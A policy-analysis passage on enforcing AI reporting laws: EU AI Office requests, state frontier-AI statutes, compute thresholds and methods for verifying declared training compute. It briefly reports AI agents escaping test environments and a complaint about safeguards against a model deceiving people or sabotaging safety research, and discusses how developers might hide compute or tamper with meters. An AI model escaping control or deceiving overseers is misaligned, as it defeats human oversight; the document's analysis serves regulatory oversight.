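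The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two sets. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

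The second set shows how the AI Office can find companies that fail to report. A training summary has to be public, so anyone can see that it's missing. A notification goes only to the Commission, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a model took, so they are unlikely to notice a missing one. To enforce the notification duty, the Commission might do well to ask every company without a summary for its compute figure too.

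Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. But requests to model providers fall under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with them. A model provider that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

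After AI agents escaped their test environments, the Commission sent formal questions to several companies and began building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48, which stressed that a request for information does not establish a breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents in November. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a model provider or restricted a model under the Act.

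Uuk also cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels has so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI. That dispute is about future international rules, and refusing to join them is not in itself pressure to leave the Act unenforced.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Christoph thinks the AI Office is badly under-resourced. The unit that oversees upper-tier models is small, and there are even fewer independent experts who could evaluate them. He cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has meanwhile given the office more work, including supervising some AI products.

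The Commission has some answers to this. A single European enforcer avoids the delays of working through 27 national authorities, a well-known weakness of the EU's data protection law. The office can also get advice and information from outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, a complaint channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a secure tool through which a provider's staff can report violations. This tool, which the American proposal lacked, matters most for compute because a developer's own engineers know the true figure.

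The Commission's record with other digital laws is mixed. It opened cases under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, within months of gaining its powers, but according to Christoph none led to a fine in the first year. According to etailment, it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. So the Commission is willing to fine a large American company, though its platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

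A small office can send 30 questionnaires and notice who fails to reply, but it will find it much harder to challenge a plausible answer from a company with hundreds of engineers. Three advocacy groups make this point in an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

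### A threshold fixed in 2023

The 10^25 threshold dates from the 2023 negotiations, when very few models came near it. Counts of the models now above it differ. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, as counting more than 30, but another Tech Jacks Solutions article gives 12 for the month before. New releases are unlikely to explain so large a jump in one month, so the two figures probably count different things. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

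The threshold is becoming outdated in two ways, one a reason to raise it and the other a reason to lower it. As developers spend more on training, it covers models that are well behind the frontier. France and Germany want to raise it to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. At the same time, if training methods keep improving at the pace given earlier, increasingly capable models will fall below it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, further weakens the link between compute and capability, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) points out.

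The threshold counts the compute used for reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, because this training changes the weights, but not the compute the model uses to reason for customers. A provider could keep training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, let the model reason ten times as long on each question, and sell better answers without having to give notice.

The Act anticipates some of this. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new statute, and it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that it must do so when technology makes it necessary. Until then, a provider with a large but mediocre model can contest its classification. This should get easier as the model ages, because the test compares it with the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a small but powerful model as posing systemic risk, even if it falls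 below the threshold.

These remedies make a fixed threshold more defensible than it looks, but they don't work equally well. The provider of a mediocre model has good reason to come forward and prove its case, while the provider of a small, powerful one would rather keep quiet. Raising the threshold would put more such powerful models below it, and the AI Office would have to find and test each one without being notified.

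## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

After President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025, three states passed their own laws on the largest AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice on a replacement. The result was SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027.

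### Which companies the laws cover

All three laws use the same compute test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Biden's order used the same figure as its main threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the definition almost word for word.

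The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's original test was based on compute spending and also covered some distilled models. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a company that spent $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one would have been subject to the law. The final definition has no distillation clause.

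None of the three laws requires developers to routinely tell the state how much compute they used. The report that accompanies a new model must give its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York and Illinois make large developers register, but the Illinois form asks only for names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that puts its own total at 9 × 10^25 operations can conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and the state has no figure to check. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, which everyone expects to be covered, but it could matter for a newcomer. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model qualifies.

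### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

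With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only the basic facts about the model.

The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules often do not cover. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from this internal use. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

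The deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident" differ, as do several of the enforcement rules:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
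| Registration | None | By January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the safety framework only from January 1, 2028 |

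If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other incidents, California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly may have longer to report. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

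The definition of an incident covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury or leads to a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service steals a company's weights, the company may therefore not have to report the theft for months, even though a warning would be most useful during that time.

### Fines, and who can ask for them

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalty. None of the laws lets the state withdraw a model from the market, as the European Commission can.

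In California and Illinois, the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must still report incidents, but neither state can fine it under that clause for failing to. In the EU, by contrast, a €15 million maximum raises the cap on fines for companies with small sales.

Lawmakers in California and New York also cut the maximum fines before finishing the laws. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the state legislature. New York cut its maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

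### Protection for employees

An attorney general can act only on breaches it knows about, and a developer's own staff will often know about them first. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting their concerns. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

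If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also halt the retaliation while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

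The main gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees with responsibility for safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs and knows exactly how much compute they took may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but without SB 53's special provisions. The same bill analysis also notes that lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, even though an outside tester may be the first person to see a model fail.

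Illinois copied much of California's whistleblower scheme, but not its rule on the burden of proof. It also amended its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley describes this as a step from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification.

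From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer must show the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes.

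The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, although another clause covers cases where officials have the full version. If officials normally see only what the company leaves unredacted, they have to rely heavily on the auditor's judgement.

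That judgement may not be fully independent, since the developer chooses the auditor and an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The required audit also doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act. The auditor has to decide whether the company followed its safety framework and met the audited section's other requirements, but not whether the framework is adequate. Still, an outsider with access to internal records is far more likely to catch a false claim than an official who reads only the company's website.

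Drafts of the California and New York laws also required audits, but the final versions do not. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The Illinois law depends on competent auditors being available two years earlier than that. Mondaq lists an annual audit among the requirements of the earlier New York text.

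In California, Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about them. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Enrolment can help a state exclude bad auditors, but it does not require developers to hire good ones.

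### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

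Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

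The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan on February 10 that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

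SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable, but the separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading could reduce the fine but might not prevent it. Only the attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project cannot ask a court to decide.

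The complaint shows that publication helps with detection, because the group could compare two public documents without inside information. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, for example by writing vaguer safety plans. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, complained that SB 53 requires little more of a company than adopting a safety plan of its choice and being honest about it.

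### New York's register of developers

New York is the first of the three states to set up a dedicated office for its law, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that DIGIT had just appointed its first full-time employee and that more would follow. The office can also draw on staff at the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks.

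Governor Kathy Hochul announced that registration would start in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The online portal is now open, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. They will also pay fees that fund the office. The state's attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The centre could give the state some of the technical expertise that a small office lacks.

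The state can act against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the penalty is $1,000 a day after a hearing, the same as in Illinois, so a full year without registration would cost $365,000. The office must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which may be more useful than the penalty because it would expose a well-known developer that had not filed.

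### Whether a $1 million fine matters

For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million fine is about 0.6%. For Alphabet, a $3 million fine is roughly 0.001% of annual revenue. The EU's cap for Alphabet is more than €9 billion, about three thousand times that amount.

Such fines fall far short of the deterrence condition for a valuable breach. If a developer gained $200 million by breaking the law, as in the earlier hypothetical example, California would have to prove 200 separate violations to take the gain away, even if it caught every breach. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. A court might count every missing document separately, but one product launch seems unlikely to produce 200 violations.

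Defenders of the laws can reply that a violation can hurt a company beyond the fine. A finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers, especially banks and hospitals that have to justify their choice of suppliers. It could also help plaintiffs suing under other laws, because SB 53 leaves those rights and remedies intact. Someone harmed by a model, for example, could try to use a broken promise in the company's framework as evidence of negligence.

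Attorneys general are already using older laws against AI companies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter from several states asserting that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes in connection with a security breach. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit alleging that the company and Altman concealed serious risks from the public. These are unproven allegations. In a deception case, a state can compare what a company did with the specific promises in its published safety framework.

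Investors are another source of pressure. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important legal risks, and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something material. A $1 million fine is too small to worry shareholders by itself, but evidence that the company misdescribed its safety practices might worry them.

This reply is fairly convincing for false public statements but much less so for incidents, because reports of them are confidential. All three states exempt these reports from public records laws, and the annual summaries that officials publish must be anonymous. A developer that conceals an incident faces bad publicity only if somebody exposes it, so protecting employees matters more than the size of the fine.

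### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where there is such a conflict. Congress has so far not overridden these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that, according to Mondaq, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department can ask a court to block one, for instance by arguing that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states, but the law stays in force unless a judge agrees.

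The administration is also pursuing a single federal law, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* noted in 2026 that New York's separate standard was in tension with that aim. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. In late November, New York was still preparing to enforce its law.

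If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, their duties and protections would disappear. Attorneys general could no longer seek these penalties, Illinois developers would not need auditors, and safety frameworks would become voluntary again. Claims under ordinary consumer protection law might survive, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the override.

States could still have a role if a federal standard replaced their own rules. California can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option but failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law, so the state attorney general could still sue. Illinois has a similar arrangement but, unlike California, accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

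Even a failed override attempt can weaken compliance. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, and a developer that expects Congress to abolish them before then has little reason to start preparing its records.

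## Proposals for checking a reported compute figure

Every reporting law described so far relies mainly on the developer's own compute figure, which the three state laws don't routinely require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check such a figure.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a reported compute figure. Most are meant for treaties between rival states, where a government might help its companies hide a violation. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it can demand documents and punish false answers.

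### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work that a set of chips could have done in a given period with the work that their owner declares. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, that runs for 90 days (about 7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the owner declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training a model, 1.2 × 10^26 for answering customers' requests and 4 × 10^25 for experiments. Those add up to 2.5 × 10^26, which leaves about 6 × 10^25 of the total, or a fifth, unexplained.

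Under a 10^26 threshold, a whole reportable run would take up 32% of the cluster's work for the quarter, so this remainder is too small to contain one. A second quarter with the same remainder would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the authority has to add up remainders for as long as a training run might last. It also has to check the declared model, which is only 10^25 FLOP below the threshold. If another 3% of the cluster's work went into that model undeclared, the model reached the threshold and the developer should have reported it. Under the EU's 10^25 threshold, the same 3% could contain an entire reportable run.

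The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain number in the calculation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. If the chips in the example ran at 50%, they performed 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the unexplained part grows to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority would then have to seriously consider the possibility of a hidden reportable run, even though the declaration has not changed.

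Counting chip-hours avoids part of this problem. Electricity meters on the servers can record when chips are active. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if run efficiently. At 50% utilisation, the declared training run needs 50 million chip-hours. An honest developer that achieved only 40% would have used 62.5 million, and the extra 12.5 million would look suspicious. At 50% utilisation, those extra hours would be enough for 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

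To reduce such false alarms, the authority could assume the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice on similar work, and help developers with lower utilisation reach it. This seems workable for a threshold of 10^26 on a cluster of this size, but for 10^25 the uncertainty is larger than the run the authority is looking for.

An unexplained remainder justifies asking questions but doesn't prove a breach. Baker and colleagues propose that the authority first ask for clarification and then, if necessary, investigate the site more closely. In an extreme case, the authority could demand that the owner switch the cluster off in the meantime. A shutdown would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price the paper uses for Nvidia's H100, so the authority would need good evidence before demanding one.

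### Checking that the declared work took place

The authority can check that the declared training took place by repeating a small part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The authority then picks two consecutive copies at random, trains the earlier one on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one.

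The authority needs to repeat only a small part of the recorded computation. If a tenth of the recorded intervals are false and the authority tests 30 at random, the chance that it picks at least one false interval is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. In a record with 10,000 intervals of equal length, repeating 30 takes 0.3% of the original compute.

The two results will rarely match exactly, because chips round their numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. The authority therefore has to allow for small differences, and Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might be able to fabricate records that pass. Tests that would reliably expose such records still need research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the work also has to be repeated in a data centre that both sides trust, which they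 call "a tall order" for rival states. This should be easier for a regulator and a company in the same country, though the company would still worry about a copy of its weights leaving the building.

### Registers and inspections

An authority also needs to know how many chips there are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors and comparing them with the clusters that owners have declared. The authority could register new chips at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Baker and colleagues propose then checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips until the end of their working lives. Chips already in use are harder to register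 because many have changed hands.

Governments could also register data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10 megawatts can power about 14,000 of them if we ignore cooling and other equipment. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take almost seven months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but only three weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A register of sites above 10 megawatts would therefore suit California's threshold much better than the EU's. Newer chips do more work per watt, which shortens both times.

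Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips because they think searching for secret data centres is less reliable. Dispersed or undeclared hardware weakens any threshold based on the size of a single cluster.

Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will cheat where it is least likely to be caught. If an authority would detect 90% of false reports about registered clusters but only 20% of unregistered clusters, p in the deterrence condition p × S > G is closer to 20%. At 20%, the sanction for the invented developer that stood to gain $200 million would have to exceed $1 billion, however well the authority checked registered clusters.

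A register shows who owns the chips, and an inspection can confirm they are where the owner says they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But inspectors can't tell by looking at the chips what they computed months earlier. Inspections are also labour-intensive, so an authority can't use them to watch every cluster continuously.

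### Power use

The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling if they were H100s. An electricity bill can therefore expose a false claim about a cluster's size or the months in which it ran. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that monitoring electricity use needs the cooperation of power companies and works best alongside satellite images. It is less useful for small sites, because large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also use a lot of electricity around the clock.

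The pattern of power use might show whether the chips were training a model, which a bill doesn't. During training, the chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this rhythm would appear in the power use of a whole data centre. In its illustration, the cycle repeats 0.9 times a second for training and 0.5 times a second for fine-tuning, while answering users' requests produces no such rhythm. In a real building, the signal may fade before it reaches the meter.

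*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put a sensor around the supply cable of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most developers use for AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. They taught a detection program using only examples of permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training. When it monitored the current continuously, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

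It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an authority would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that occurred on many chips together. The program also has to learn from a complete and genuine recording of permitted work, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording. The experiment is still a clear advance, because seven months earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published study that measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

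### Purchases and cloud records

Large training runs also show up in a company's spending. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Auditors could check whether a company's spending fits the compute it declares, and whether the declared use makes commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A company can forge documents, but it would be hard to hide forgery on this scale from the staff who handle the real ones.

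When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own record of their use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could estimate the compute of each job with the same multiplication as for the 100,000-chip cluster. The provider would add up the estimates for a customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours on the bill. The bill is good evidence because the provider has little reason to leave off hours it could charge for.

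Providers also record the type of chip, the network layout and the power used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. It cites programs that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who were trying to disguise their workloads.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which providers would check that a developer had notified the government before giving the developer access to large-scale compute. This would help with developers that file nothing, a case that the American survey and the European duty both handled badly. But a provider sees only its own machines, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that providers would need a platform for sharing information. And a company that trains on its own chips, as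 Google does, has no outside provider to check on it.

### Interviews with staff

Building a frontier model takes a lot of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. An authority could ask the same narrow questions of the people who schedule training runs, maintain the data centre and pay the bills, and compare their answers. If an engineer remembers a run lasting four months and the company reported two, the authority has good reason to ask for the logs.

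Baker and colleagues suggest that companies routinely send relevant employees to these interviews, so that an employee who reports a violation doesn't stand out. This would supplement US state whistleblower laws.

Interviews are cheap and need no new technology, but it is hard to say how well they would work. Employees may be loyal to the company or know only their own part of a project, and a company could involve only a few trusted people in a violation. Baker and colleagues add that as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

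### Signed records from the hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, propose hardware that would directly count the operations an AI chip performs. Each chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could record the chip's work. It would sign its records with a secret digital key, so anyone could check that a record came from that device and hadn't been changed.

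The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, for instance that a model's training took less than 10^26 FLOP. The authority would learn that the developer had stayed below the threshold, but not the exact figure. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a sensor would cause the device to delete its key, and the device could no longer sign anything. Such statements would be the most direct evidence discussed here, but they would cover only chips in these enclosures.

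A simpler option is to use the counters that already track the H100's operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them, so they are suitable mainly for checking companies that cooperate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another simpler option, a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the traffic for later checks without changing the chips, but so far only a design outline exists.

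### What works now and what would take years

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the closest to ready. They expect that, without much more research, violators could get around both the security features inside chips and the sensors outside them. Most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they studied need years of work. The exception is one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

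*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a longer estimate for counters built into chips, with development taking 18 months to four years and enough of the new chips coming into use four years after that. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Among the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

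Some of these estimates conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate doesn't include installing the devices, and adding them to existing chips avoids the wait for new chips. The estimates also depend on whom the hardware has to resist, since a meter that stops a company from understating its compute is much easier to build than one that a hostile government can't defeat.

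The evidence available today is useful for enforcing a domestic reporting law. A company that carried out a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reported nothing would find it very hard to explain its electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud invoices. The same evidence could not show whether a run took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators could start with large discrepancies and leave close cases until better meters exist.

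### Secrets, tampering and cost

Companies fear that these checks would expose their trade secrets, because an authority needs the model's weights, code and data to repeat part of a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the run in a facility that both sides guard, where a lot of information can go in but only a short answer can come out. A yes or no carries one bit, far too little to leak the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Power and billing records are less sensitive, and a regulator that only wants to know the total compute can often start with those.

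Someone may also tamper with the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that existing techniques, such as chips that accept only approved software, could in principle stop most tampering an ordinary company would try. A government laboratory could alter individual chips but not thousands of them, so the greater danger is that a state compromises the design or the factory. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about current chips, citing an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends hardware that reveals tampering even if it can't prevent it. That is a sensible standard for a domestic law, which could treat a broken seal as a violation.

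The proposals vary widely in cost. Putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of devices, while putting one on each server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. No government is likely to require that just to check a compute report, especially when it hasn't yet tried requesting invoices.

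### Who controls the chips

The most serious political objection concerns hardware that can also shut down a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which a chip needs a digital licence and drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. A state that issued these licences could use them against a rival, or against an ally in a trade dispute. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to refuse such hardware. Even a simple register could help an oppressive government decide whose computers to seize.

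Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states share control, so that no single government could change the rules. Baker and colleagues mention a weaker licence, which would let the authority see what the owner had approved but not block it.

A chip that only measures its work seems much safer, but it may still have some of this problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if the owner doesn't install it. Whoever approves the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one. A domestic reporting law doesn't need this power, because the authority can already fine a company that fails to report. The law could instead require a meter that keeps working without updates, although an outdated meter would be less secure.

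## Chip export controls and checks on cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that surveyed AI developers in 2024, also decides which American technology may leave the country. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls don't require anyone to report a training run, but they have a longer enforcement record than any AI reporting law. As with reporting rules, BIS has to find out who holds large amounts of compute when the holder may want to hide it.

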